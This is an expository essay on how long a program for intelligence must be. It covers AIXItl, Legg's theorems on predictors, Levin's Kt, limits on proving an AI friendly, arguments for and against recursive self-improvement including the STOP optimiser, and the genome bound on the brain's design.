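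AIXItl's length grows only with the logarithm of l · t · l_P, because only those three numbers change in the code. Raising l from a thousand bits to a billion adds roughly 20 bits. Commenters on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the debate about program length, estimated that the code would take between one page and about 300 lines. At 40 characters a line, 300 lines is 96,000 bits.

AIXItl's running time per step is of the order 2^l · t, because it runs about 2^l programs. If l is 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters of text, AIXItl takes about 10^301 times as long as each of those programs. The search for proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

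More computing power raises the largest feasible l only slightly. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten years at that rate would add about 33 bits to l, or four characters.

### A program that looks for minds

One LessWrong commenter suggested a more direct construction, a program that goes through all programs in order of length, tests each one with hard questions, and prints the first one that answers them well. If this search program prints a superintelligence, the shortest program for that superintelligence can't be longer than the search program. The commenter saw no reason why the search program should exceed a megabyte (about eight million bits) and expected it to be much shorter. This was a plausible guess, since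 the code for listing and running programs is tiny and the test makes up nearly all of the length.

Another commenter asked how the examiner could set questions that it couldn't answer itself. The examiner only needs to check answers, which is often much easier than finding them. For example, it can multiply two large primes and ask for the factors of the product. With unlimited time the examiner could find the factors too, so this difference matters only if each candidate has a time limit.

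A more serious worry is that a program might pass because it happens to contain a table of the right answers. The remedy is to make the test longer than the programs. There are fewer than 2^8,000,001 programs of up to eight million bits, and each gives one list of answers. If the correct list is ten million bits long and resembles coin tosses, the chance that any of these programs matches it by accident is less than 1 in 2^1,999,999. A longer test adds very little to the length of the search program, which can generate the questions by a rule and needs only a few more bits to state how many there are.

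A short program could produce all the answers to generated questions by generating the same questions and solving them by brute force, so the answers are not really random like coin tosses. The time limit excludes this program if it is slow. If it is fast, it can solve the problems, unlike a table of answers that is right by luck.

The test must also be broad, or the search will find a program that factors numbers and does nothing else. Legg built a computable approximation to Υ, the universal measure of intelligence, using random programs in a minimal programming language as environments. A search could use a similar test. But *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) points out that this type of search assumes a fast way to verify each candidate. When a task or an agent involves chance, a single good result proves little, so the examiner has to repeat the trials.

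If the shortest suitable mind is a megabyte long, the search must first try about 10^2,400,000 shorter programs. The mind it prints would be fast, because it has passed a test with a time limit. So even a fast mind can have a low K if a short but extremely slow program can produce its code.

### A universe that evolves minds

The third construction replaces the list of programs with evolution. Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* describes a hypothetical 400-bit program for a universe in which life appears, evolves intelligence and eventually builds a civilisation spanning galaxies. The program's output includes everything this civilisation learns, yet the whole output has a complexity of only 400 bits. Yudkowsky considered even this an overestimate and was willing to bet that a Turing machine with 15 internal states could produce such a universe. There are 64^30 such machines if they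 use two symbols, so 180 bits are enough to specify any one.

Nobody has shown that a particular program of this size produces life. The figures are also no larger than Kolmogorov's estimate of the additive constant, so the difference between 180 and 400 bits means little until someone specifies the reference machine.

A simulated universe isn't much use as a mind unless we can find the minds in it. Picking out one item among N takes about log₂ N bits, so pointing to one of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe would take only 266 bits. The address of one particular brain is much longer because Yudkowsky's simulation of our universe includes every quantum branch, or every way chance events could have turned out. Each event with two equally likely outcomes adds a bit to the address.

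The address can be much shorter if any mind will do. As a LessWrong commenter noted, if AIs filled the universe for most of its history, it might take little information to point to one. If one location in a thousand contained a suitable mind, about ten bits would be enough.

The program can also use a selection rule instead of an address. Yudkowsky describes a program that simulates 10^44 organisms, one estimate of the number that have ever lived on Earth, makes them compete, and prints the winner. However intricate the winner's biology looks, its complexity is at most that of the program, including the rules of the competition. This holds only if the program generates its mutations by a fixed formula. If someone made a few million truly random changes to the simulation, a full description of the result would have to list them. Even at one computing step per organism, a machine that performs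 10^21 steps a second would need about three million billion years to run the program.

Yudkowsky also considers asking the whole civilisation a question by flashing a message across its universe, with instructions for replying. The program then doesn't have to pick out a mind, but the message and the code for reading the reply make it longer.

### Figures for real code

In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) consider whether efficient intelligence follows from a few simple principles. They note that general-purpose learning algorithms fit easily into 100 lines of Python, or about 32,000 bits at 40 characters a line, not counting the Python interpreter. With infinite computing power and ever more data, such an algorithm eventually predicts any source at least as well as any other computable predictor. They add that this doesn't show whether equally general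 algorithms could run on realistic hardware, or whether efficient ones would be simple.

The Monte Carlo AIXI of Veness and colleagues runs on realistic hardware. It replaces AIXI's sum over all programs with a weighted mixture of prediction trees, which guess the next bit from at most the last 32 to 96 bits, depending on the game. Smaller trees get more weight, which keeps some of AIXI's preference for simplicity. The agent also samples possible futures instead of going through them all, using between 250 and 25,000 samples per move for its best results.

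Without knowing the rules in advance, the agent learned eight small games almost perfectly, including noughts and crosses and a poker game with three cards. It needed five million rounds of interaction to learn the poker game. In a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 possible states, it learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

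According to a LessWrong comment, the program compiles to 3 MB, or about 25 million bits, almost all of it mathematical libraries. A user who had tested the program wrote that a hundred years of Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, wouldn't let it tell two faces apart in photographs. Joel Veness replied that he agreed about the images but expected a century of faster hardware to improve the agent significantly.

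Veness explained that the main problem was data. The agent can learn only very simple structure from a reasonable amount of data, and where there is no such structure, it does little better than learning by rote. He added that more computing power would never bring the agent close to full Solomonoff induction. The 3 MB is therefore an upper limit on the program length needed to learn these small games, but we can't infer from it how long a program with human abilities would be.

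### Adding a time limit

The 3 MB figure and the estimates for AIXItl came in reply to a question from Anna Salamon, who was writing about how simple intelligence is and what this implies for AI forecasts. She had defined k(x, y) as the length of the shortest program that reaches an intelligence of at least x, as measured by Υ, when the reference machine may run for at most y steps. k never increases when more time is allowed, and never decreases when more intelligence is required.

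Salamon read the AIXI results as showing that, for any x that a computer can reach, k(x, y) becomes "pretty small" as y grows without limit, although Legg had proved that sufficiently powerful predictors need long programs. The results don't establish how large k(x, y) is when y is the amount of computation a brain or a data centre can perform.

The two quantities can be far apart, as one of Hutter's examples shows. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number. A program that recovers a secret message by trying every possible factor takes only a few lines, so AIXI would need very little information to learn the task. But for keys of ordinary size, the program would never finish in practice. A program that recovers the message within an hour may have to be much longer, if one exists at all.

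Under Salamon's definition, the search program also doesn't count as a short, efficient mind. Its search time counts toward y if it is treated as the mind's program, and if only the finished mind runs, that mind's full length counts. Setting an upper limit on k for a realistic y requires an actual program that runs within that y, and Monte Carlo AIXI provides one only for a low x.

### Levin's measure and the difficulty of building AI

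Levin's Kt, the measure of difficulty in the C-test, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so it doesn't need a time limit fixed in advance. It corresponds to the time a search through programs takes. If either of two programs might solve a problem and nobody knows which is faster, running both at half speed gives the answer in at most twice the time of the faster one. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, describes how to extend this to all programs by giving each program of length ℓ a fraction 2^−ℓ of the computer's time.

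With this method, a 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps finishes after about 1,000 · 2^10, or a million, total steps. A 20-bit program that needs only 10 steps finishes after about ten million. The shorter program finishes first although it is a hundred times slower, because each extra bit delays a program as much as doubling its running time. Levin (2026) states in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, first published in 1984, that trying candidates in order of Kt is, up to a constant factor, the fastest way to solve any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

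That constant factor is about 2^ℓ, which is far too large to be practical for a mind of a million bits. Hutter's 2002 paper *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* avoids it by searching for proofs that a program is correct and fast, so that only one fast program needs to run for long. Salamon and colleagues report that the algorithm's running time is within a factor of five of the best provable limit, plus an additive constant that is also impractically large.

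In the LessWrong post *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a user called Squark argues that designing a general AI from scratch may be intractable if the AI's code has a high Kt, which includes the time needed to produce the code. Squark conjectured that finding the most intelligent program, on a measure that penalises slow agents, takes time exponential in the program's length. A commenter replied that a designer could avoid this long search by quickly writing an AI that starts by doing the search itself. Squark answered that such an AI would take so long to start up that it would score poorly.

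Squark had no proof of the conjecture but offered several analogies, including one with NP-complete problems, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. Anyone who could solve these problems quickly could also, under certain assumptions, carry out a time-limited form of Solomonoff induction. Evolution is the obvious counterexample, since it did produce intelligence. Squark suggested that it succeeded by an extraordinary accident. In an infinite universe such accidents happen somewhere, and observers exist only where they happen.

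The analogy depends on NP-complete problems having no fast algorithms, which nobody has proved; this is the open question known as P versus NP. Commenters also pointed out that simple rules of thumb often work well on such problems. For the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of many cities, people routinely use methods that find good tours without guaranteeing the best one. Someone else replied that for many problems, no fast method can guarantee an approximation better than a certain limit unless P equals NP.

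Another commenter objected that builders want any working program, not necessarily the shortest. This is a good objection to using K to measure difficulty. Suppose the shortest working AI is 1,000 bits long, but one in 2^50 of all million-bit programs also works. Testing programs in order of length would take about 2^1000 tries. Testing million-bit programs at random would take about 2^50, or a million billion, which is a lot of computation but not an absurd amount.

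Kt can take this abundance into account. Levin also defined a conditional version, Kt(x|s), which is the Kt of x when s is supplied as input. Let s be the test. A 200-bit loop that generates million-bit candidates by a fixed formula and tests each one would print a working AI after about 2^50 tests. If each test takes 2^40 steps, the Kt of that AI given the test is at most about 200 + 50 + 40 = 290, well below 1,000. Squark's argument therefore survives the objection if every working AI, not only the shortest, has a high Kt.

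But those 200 bits slow down only a blind search, which would take 2^200 times as long because it has to find the loop first. A programmer can just write the loop. Builders can use everything else they know in the same way, so the relevant quantity is the Kt of an AI given all their knowledge, software and data. This could be low even if the Kt of the same AI without that information is enormous. Squark allowed for one such source of information, the human brain, and expected that using it would probably take a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

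In the comments, Squark cited theorem proving as a creative task at which the AI of the time failed. Genewein and colleagues mention recent results by AI systems, including a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Developers trained such systems on large amounts of human writing, without reverse-engineering a brain. A defender of Squark could say that the hard part still came from human brains, but if so, text was enough to transfer much of it.

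## Must a more capable mind have a longer program?

A short program can do a great deal with unlimited running time, but some abilities need a long program even then. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked whether a program that a computer can run could be both simple and nearly as general as Solomonoff induction. He proved that any program able to predict a wide enough range of sequences must be long. He extended the result to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict the consequences of their actions.

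Legg considers infinite sequences of 0s and 1s that a program can generate. A predictor is a program that reads the digits so far and always prints a guess for the next one. It has unlimited time, memory and data. It learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes, even if nobody can tell which mistake was the last. The complexity K(ω) of a sequence ω is the length of the shortest program that prints it digit by digit for ever.

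### A sequence that the predictor always gets wrong

For any predictor p, Legg constructs a binary sequence on which p gets every digit wrong. The first digit is the opposite of p's first guess, and each later digit is the opposite of what p guesses when given the digits before it.

Suppose p guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie, and each digit of the sequence is the opposite of p's guess. The first guess is 0, so the first digit is 1. The second guess is 1, so the second digit is 0. Now there is a tie, so p guesses 0 and the third digit is 1. p gets every digit wrong, even though the sequence is 101010…, one of the simplest there is.

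A program that prints such a sequence consists of p and a short loop that runs p and flips each guess. Let K(p) be the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses as p, and suppose the loop takes d bits. Then

K(ω) ≤ K(p) + d.

The loop is the same for every predictor, so d is a constant. Now suppose that p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It doesn't learn the ω made from its own guesses, so K(ω) must be greater than n. It follows that

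K(p) ≥ K(ω) − d > n − d.

If the loop takes 1,000 bits, a million-bit predictor fails on at least one sequence with a complexity of at most 1,001,000 bits. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to a billion bits must be longer than 999,999,000 bits, or about 125 megabytes.

Random guessing doesn't avoid the problem. The loop can estimate the probabilities that p gives the two digits and print the less likely one, so p does no better than chance.

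The theorem concerns predictors that learn every sequence up to some complexity. A very simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences, so a complicated world doesn't necessarily require a complicated predictor. For example, a sequence of a million coin tosses followed by endless 0s has a complexity of about a million bits, but a program that always guesses 0 makes no mistakes after the first million digits. Another short program can learn every sequence that repeats a fixed block of digits, however long and random the block.

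Legg also showed that some sequences have no short predictor, so a predictor may need to be long even to learn a single sequence. He described a program that collects all predictors shorter than n bits and always copies the guess of the one with the fewest mistakes so far. He then took the sequence that this program always gets wrong. At every digit the predictor with the best record makes another mistake, so the number of mistakes grows without limit for every predictor in the collection. No predictor shorter than n bits can therefore learn this sequence, although the sequence's own complexity is only slightly more than n.

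### One enormous number

Legg also proved that predictors of almost the minimum length exist. For every n, some predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n and has a length of at most

n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) + a constant.

For n = one billion, the logarithmic term adds only about 60 bits.

To predict the next digit, Legg's predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel, finds one whose output agrees with the digits so far, and uses that program's next digit. Some of these programs get stuck, and no general method can tell a stuck program from a slow one. Legg therefore builds in h, the number of programs of up to n bits that go on printing forever. After seeing k digits, the predictor waits until h programs have printed k + 1 digits each, and ignores the rest.

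Suppose there are only five programs. Three print digits forever, one gets stuck after two digits and one after four, so h is 3. From the fifth digit on, only the three endless programs can still produce a digit, so the predictor always waits for exactly those three. One of them generates the sequence, and the predictor drops any other as soon as its output disagrees with the observed digits.

There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of up to n bits, so writing down h takes up to about n + 1 bits. The rest of the predictor is a fixed piece of code, so nearly all of a billion-bit predictor of this kind is a single number, which contains no facts about physics, language or people. No short program can calculate h from n, because the predictor could then use that program instead of storing h, and would be far shorter than the first theorem allows.

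Legg noted that this extra complexity must be information that a predictor can't learn by observing the sequence. This is very different from what people usually mean when they call a mind complex. A person's knowledge of chemistry or French takes many bits to store, but it comes from experience.

### How AIXItl can be so short

The theorem covers only predictors that a computer can run, so it doesn't apply to AIXI, whose one-line formula seems far too short for its generality. AIXItl's code, at most about 96,000 bits by the estimates above, also seems far too short, but AIXItl does run on a computer. If we reward it for correct guesses, there must therefore be a fairly simple sequence that it can't learn.

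One such sequence consists of the opposite of each of AIXItl's guesses. With a 1,000-bit loop, the sequence's complexity is at most about 97,000 bits, even if the user allows AIXItl to consider programs of up to a billion bits. AIXItl fails to predict the sequence because it considers only programs that need at most t steps per digit, and a program that prints the opposite of AIXItl's guesses has to run AIXItl, which takes about 2^l · t steps. Raising t doesn't help, because it also slows AIXItl and therefore the program that runs it.

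Legg proved more generally that one fixed, short program can learn to predict every sequence for which some program, from some point on, prints the first n digits in fewer than 2^n steps. After seeing n digits, Legg's predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and uses the first one whose output agrees with the observations. Both limits rise with n, so the predictor eventually runs the right program for enough steps to print the next digit. The same predictor works even if the sequence has a complexity of a billion bits. The proof also works with a limit of 2^(2^n) steps, or any other limit that a computer can calculate.

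A sequence that needs a long predictor must therefore be very slow to generate. However fast the time limit grows, generating a sequence that needs a long enough predictor will repeatedly exceed it.

The first theorem also holds for measures of complexity that count running time. Flipping a digit takes almost no time, so the sequence that defeats p takes hardly any longer to generate than p takes to make its guesses. If the measure adds the logarithm of the time per digit to the program's length, much as Levin's Kt does, then a predictor that learns every sequence up to level n must itself be at about level n or above. Greater generality therefore requires a longer program or more running time. AIXItl, for example, has a short program and an enormous running time.

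### Hard sequences in our world

If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had carried out 10^20 computing steps per second since the Big Bang, the total would be about 10^118 steps, which is less than 2^400. So nothing in our universe could have calculated the 400th digit of a sequence if that digit takes 2^400 steps. A hard sequence may still have many digits that are easy to calculate, because it only has to exceed the limit for infinitely many digits. But any process that a computer can simulate with reasonable effort generates sequences that Legg's short program can learn.

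That leaves true randomness and physical processes that no computer can simulate, if there are any. Legg's theorems don't cover such processes, and no predictor can learn true randomness, however long its program. So it seems very unlikely that a mind in our world would need a long program for the reason in Legg's proof.

But Legg's short program needs unlimited time and data, which no real mind has. Suppose a cipher turns a secret 1,000-bit key into an endless stream of digits, taking a microsecond per digit. Legg's program would eventually learn to predict the stream, but it might have to try about 2^1000 keys first. A predictor with the key built in is 1,000 bits longer and makes no mistakes. So under a realistic time limit, a longer program can be much more capable if it contains the right bits, such as the key.

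A practical predictor can also lose every round of a guessing game to an opponent that has a copy of it. Suppose the predictor takes a millisecond per guess and the opponent has a slightly faster computer. The opponent can run the copy before each move and play the digit it didn't guess. A second predictor, only 1,000 bits longer than the first, could watch this game and predict all the opponent's moves. The first predictor loses because the opponent has a copy of its program, and making the program longer wouldn't help if the opponent got a copy of the new version.

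### What Legg's second theorem puts beyond proof

Legg's second theorem combines the first with the argument behind Chaitin's theorem. The argument starts with a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, that proves only true statements. A program can go through all the system's proofs until it finds one for a statement of the form "p learns every sequence of complexity up to n", and then print p.

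If the fixed part of this program again takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the whole program is little more than 10,000 bits long. But by the first theorem, any predictor with this ability has a complexity above 999,000 bits, so a program this short can't print one. The system therefore contains no such proof for any p, although infinitely many predictors have the ability.

Legg estimated that for reasonable axioms and reference machines, proofs become impossible around n = 1,000. He concluded that no one can discover extremely powerful prediction algorithms through mathematics, and that at some point their development must become mainly experimental.

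This conclusion is too strong for useful AI. The unprovable statement covers every sequence up to complexity n, including those that take too long to compute ever to occur. Legg's paper also proves that one short program learns all sequences below the 2^n time limit, and many of these have a complexity far above 1,000 bits. We can therefore prove very broad guarantees about the sequences that might matter to us. Such guarantees are harder to prove for a predictor that is also fast enough to use. Legg's weaker point, that a highly complex theory of prediction would be very difficult to analyse, still stands.

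### Can anyone prove that an AI is friendly?

Yudkowsky wanted a mathematical proof that a self-improving AI would keep the goals its designers gave it. The proof would cover the program, not how events in the physical world would turn out. In 2006 Legg sketched an argument on his blog that such a proof was impossible for a powerful AI, but the argument failed and he abandoned it. His published theorems are separate from that argument and are not in doubt.

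The second theorem suggests a separate argument. A proof that an AI is both powerful and friendly would include a proof that it is powerful. So if nobody can prove that an AI's power is above a certain level, nobody can prove that an AI is both above that level and friendly.

The simplest solution is to prove safety without proving capability. For example, a chess program could have two parts. The inner part, which can be any program, proposes a move, and the outer part plays it if it is legal. If the move is illegal or the inner part takes too long, the outer part plays the first legal move on a list instead. We can easily prove that the whole program never makes an illegal move, and the proof is the same regardless of how long the inner part is or how well it plays.

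Legg's contradiction arises because "p learns every sequence up to n" implies that p is long. His barrier doesn't apply to "p never makes an illegal move", because very short programs can satisfy that too. Nor does it apply to "p is friendly", if a program that does nothing counts as friendly.

Researchers can also assume that an agent is highly capable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, studied agents with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. Its researchers tested these agents in theory on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does than if both do. They proved that such an agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself if each can read the other's code. These agents are by definition more capable than any real one, and a result about a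 simple game is still far from a result about an AI acting in the world.

Another reply is that builders don't have to judge arbitrary programs, because they can choose what to build. Rice's theorem states that no general method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Yampolskiy (2015), in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, lists this as an obstacle for an AI that searches through arbitrary programs for a better version of itself, but accepts that programs designed for a specific purpose can avoid the problem. For example, a programmer can write a loop that counts down from ten and prove that it ends, even though no general method can decide this for every loop. Chip engineers already use machine-checked proofs for designs with more than a hundred million transistors.

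Builders who insist on a proof of safety will have to reject some designs that are safe but cannot be proved safe. Their approach would fail for this reason only if every sufficiently capable design were among them, which nobody has shown. A bigger problem may be that nobody has a definition of "friendly" as short and exact as the rules of chess to use in a proof.

Yampolskiy also mentions an obstacle unrelated to program length. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system that is expressive enough can't prove that everything it proves is true. Suppose an AI replaces itself only after proving that the replacement is safe. It might reason that the new version will act only on what that version has proved, and that whatever the new version proves is true. If both versions use the same formal system, the AI can't prove the second claim, even if the new version is an identical copy.

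Some researchers thought this would matter little in practice, because an AI could prove specific facts about its successor's code, as today's program-checkers do, and could choose a successor that is easy to check. Others replied that the first AI can't foresee the detailed code of its millionth successor, so it needs some general reason to trust the whole line. They seem right that checking one successor at a time gives the first AI no proof about the millionth, but it may not need proof if a very high probability that the millionth can be trusted is enough.

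### Can a closed system improve itself?

A different argument uses program length to conclude that an AI can't improve itself at all. A closed system receives no information from outside and has no source of true randomness, so its initial program determines everything it will become. This supposedly means that its Kolmogorov complexity can't grow. If greater intelligence requires greater complexity, a closed AI can never become more intelligent.

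Matt Mahoney, a programmer known for his work on data compression, included a version of this argument among those against recursive self-improvement (RSI) in *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), a post to SL4, an email list about advanced AI and other future technologies. In his version, no Turing machine can output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity.

Taken literally, this is false. Peter de Blanc, another member of the list, described a machine that prints a copy of itself with the model number increased by one. It has infinitely many descendants, all different, but only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first. So some machine in the line must print one more complex than itself.

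The growth is tiny, though. We can specify the billionth descendant with only the first machine, an instruction to let it reproduce, and the number one billion, which takes 30 bits plus a few more to mark where it ends. Thomas McCabe (2008) replied with the general rule that the complexity of a program's output is at most the sum of the program's complexity, its input's complexity, and a small constant. So for practical purposes, the complexity of a closed system doesn't grow.

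The argument still needs a link between complexity and intelligence, and the halting problem seems to provide one. Suppose a solver can tell, for every program of up to N bits, whether the program ever stops. We can then write a program that runs the solver on its own code and does the opposite of the answer. If the answer is that the program stops, the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops. The solver is wrong about this program, so the program must be longer than N bits. But the program consists of the solver and perhaps 1,000 bits of extra code, so the solver must be longer than N − 1,000 bits. This is Legg's construction with halting in place of prediction.

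A solver for all programs of up to a million bits therefore needs more than 999,000 bits, and a closed system that starts with 100,000 bits can never become one. People who use this argument conclude that an AI must take in complexity through its senses to solve ever harder problems.

In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky calls this last step a non sequitur. Solving the halting problem for larger programs requires more complexity, but adding complexity isn't enough to solve it. He points out that "swallowing a bucket of random bits" also makes a mind more complex. An AI that stores a million coin tosses gains a million bits of complexity without getting better at mathematics.

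Yudkowsky also argues that observing the world wouldn't help with this kind of problem. Suppose a light in the sky flashes the correct answer to every halting question. A mind that can't solve such problems can't check the answers, so it would have to trust the light from the start. A closed system with enough memory could also simulate every observation it might make, up to some length, and its own reaction to each. If some observation would have led it to a new proof, it could find that proof without observing anything. Observation does give the mind information about which part of the universe it is in.

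One reader objected that a mind could come to trust the light. If the light answers halting questions correctly, the mind can use a series of such questions to extract complete proofs of other statements, then check those proofs itself. This is a good objection to the claim about trust, but it hardly helps the closed-system argument because, as Yudkowsky notes, no light in a computable universe would always answer correctly.

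Yudkowsky also went too far when he wrote that he would "drop dead of shock" if a Turing machine with 500 internal states solved the halting problem for all machines of up to 50 states. Readers replied that such a machine exists. Among all the programs of up to N bits that eventually stop, one runs the longest. A solver that contains this program can run it, count its steps, and then run any other program of up to N bits for that many steps. If the other program hasn't stopped by then, it never will. The solver needs only N bits plus a constant. For Turing machines measured in states, the main part of the solver is known to need at most about 3N + 6 states, so a solver for 50-state machines needs well under 500.

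Yudkowsky answered that no superintelligence could reliably find that machine by reasoning or from experience. Like Legg's predictor, the solver would be vastly more capable if it had a certain string of bits, but it cannot learn which string that is.

### The argument returns

*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a later LessWrong post, answers a Twitter user who revived the argument in terms of prediction. The user defined intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions from the available information, gave each predicting program a complexity k, and concluded that no program could write a more intelligent one.

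The post points out that a worse predictor can easily be more complex, because specifying exactly how it goes wrong takes information. A commenter gave the example of a ball thrown on the Moon. One program stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. Another stores the starting position, the starting velocity and the strength of the Moon's gravity, and calculates a parabola. The second program is shorter and predicts better.

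The Twitter user may have meant something narrower. If the first program is the shortest one that reaches a certain accuracy, then any more accurate program must be at least as long, since it reaches that accuracy too. This is correct but has little to do with real AI, because a program that people wrote is almost certainly not the shortest possible for its accuracy. Its successor could be both shorter and more accurate.

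Even the shortest possible program could lead to something much more useful. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned Go by playing against itself. A version that trains for one game and a version that trains for 10^20 games differ by about four characters of code, so their complexities are nearly the same. Someone who wants to play Go now would much prefer the version that has finished the 10^20 games. McCabe similarly argued that a billion PCs may be only a little more complex than one PC but can do far more work.

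A closed AI could therefore improve by training for longer, making its code faster or running more copies of itself. But neither it nor a cleverer successor it built could find out how a coin landed without being told. This limit is a weak objection to self-improvement in practice, because a real AI is not a closed system. McCabe noted that the input to any real device is enormously complex.

### Mahoney's self-improving programs

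Mahoney wanted a model in which agents improve without outside help, so he excluded evolution by an external test of fitness and required that a parent be the sole judge of its children. In September 2008 he announced a draft paper with a definition and a "rather trivial" program that met it.

In the definition Yampolskiy summarises, a goal is a function that gives every possible output a score. A program has that goal if its score keeps rising as it gets more time, without ever reaching a maximum. One program improves on another if both have the same goal and its score eventually overtakes the other's and never falls behind again. A program is self-improving if, on a special input, it prints an improved version of itself, which can print a further improved version, and so on without end.

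An even simpler program than Mahoney's, which is de Blanc's machine with a score added, may show how little this requires. Let the score be the number that the program prints, and let version i print i plus the number of steps it is allowed. Given enough steps to print anything, each version always scores one point more than the version before it. Each version can also print the next version by raising i by one.

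The nth version differs from the first only in the number n, so its complexity is greater by about log₂ n bits. Mahoney proved a limit of this order for every program that fits his definition. Yampolskiy infers that such programs could gain only very limited knowledge in practice. This follows if knowledge means Kolmogorov complexity, but if it means what a system can do, the inference repeats the mistake in the closed-system argument. AlphaZero's complexity also grows by only a few bits while it becomes a strong player.

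The definition had a more basic problem. Denis, a member of the list, objected that there is no real difference between a program's code and its data, so a program that "rewrites itself" is an illusion. A program that solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for instance, keeps a changing list of moves in memory. Someone could mistake this list for a program that modifies itself, but the actual program never changes. Mahoney agreed that his definition didn't separate self-improvement from an ordinary program that does better with more time. In the example above, version 1 prints the same number as version 11 if it gets ten more steps.

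Another of Mahoney's arguments against self-improvement was that an agent able to test a more intelligent agent reliably would already be that intelligent. Mahoney looked for a way around this in a follow-up message. A parent could give its child problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a large number, or it could play chess against a modified copy of itself, with the loser deleted. But chess would stop being a useful test once the programs played perfectly, and nobody had proved that factoring is hard. Mahoney suspected that the children would on average be less intelligent than their parents, and that the tests would be too weak to make up for it.

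Yampolskiy offers a short proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. The proof works only if "can solve" includes everything the program might do after any amount of rewriting. In that sense, a first-year medical student can perform heart surgery, because the student could learn to. Yudkowsky dismissed this kind of reasoning in 2008 as the "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist" fallacy.

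Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) gave a working example in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. They started with a short program that improves other programs. It prompts a language model several times for a better version of a given program, scores the answers with a given utility function, and returns the best one. They then ran this improver on its own code. The resulting improver did better than the original on a small set of tasks.

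This wouldn't have satisfied Mahoney, because the scoring function came from outside and the language model itself stayed the same. It doesn't violate McCabe's rule either, because the new improver's complexity is at most the combined complexity of the old improver, the language model, the scoring function and the random choices made along the way, plus a constant. Those inputs contain far more information than a short improver needs, so the rule placed no practical limit on how good the new improver could be.

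## What does the size of the human genome say about the program for a brain?

When people began to measure minds by program length, the human brain was the only general intelligence they could examine. Nobody has the brain's program, but a brain grows from a fertilised egg, and biologists know how much DNA the egg contains. The genome bound uses this fact to argue that a brain's initial design holds no more information than the genome that builds it.

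DNA is a chain of units called bases. There are four kinds, so specifying one takes 2 bits. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and the first base in each pair determines the second, so the sequence takes about 6 billion bits, or 750 MB. A person has two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but they are so similar that the second adds little information.

A list of the brain's connections would be far longer than the genome. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, counts about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 synapses connecting them. Identifying the neuron at the far end of a synapse takes log₂ 10^11 ≈ 37 bits, so the list needs 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times as many as the genome holds. *Lost in translation* allows only one bit per synapse and still finds an "information chasm", since 10^14 bits is about 17,000 times the genome's capacity.

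The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* is large enough to list every connection between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table of which neurons connect to which has 302² entries, or about 91,000 bits, and its genome holds 200 million bits. The human genome is too small for such a table of the brain's connections, so it must contain rules for growing them. Zador's simplest example is the rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, which specifies a grid of any size. A network with 10^14 connections can therefore have a short program, just as a million digits of pi can.

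Written out in full, the bound is

K(B) ≤ G + R + E + c.

B is a newborn brain, G is the number of bits in the genome, R is the number of bits needed to describe the cell that reads it, and E is the information the growing brain takes in from outside. The constant c covers the code that combines them. The short version of the argument assumes R and E are small.

B can be any brain that works as well as a particular human brain, rather than an exact copy of it. Chance affects which neurons connect, so even identical twins have different brains, and an exact description of one brain might be nearly as long as the full list of its synapses. The program can replace chance with a formula that produces random-looking numbers, which adds almost nothing to its length.

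The bound also leaves out what a person learns. Smith (2006), in *Information content of human intelligence and life*, reviews the psychologist Thomas Landauer's attempt to measure human memory in bits. People who guessed the missing words in a passage were right 48% of the time, or 63% if they had read the passage before. Landauer took log₂(63/48) ≈ 0.4 bits per word as the amount remembered, and estimated that a person remembers about 10^9 bits over a lifetime. Smith considers the method flawed and raises the figure to about 10^10. If that is right, an adult remembers more information than the whole genome could hold.

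### From 750 megabytes to 6 kilobytes

The raw figure of 750 MB counts every base, though much of the DNA probably does nothing. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long as ours, while a pufferfish has about as many genes as a human in an eighth of the DNA. Natural selection seems to have preserved only about 8% of the human genome across mammals, or about 60 MB. If any biochemical activity counts as a function, the functional share is about 80%, or 600 MB.

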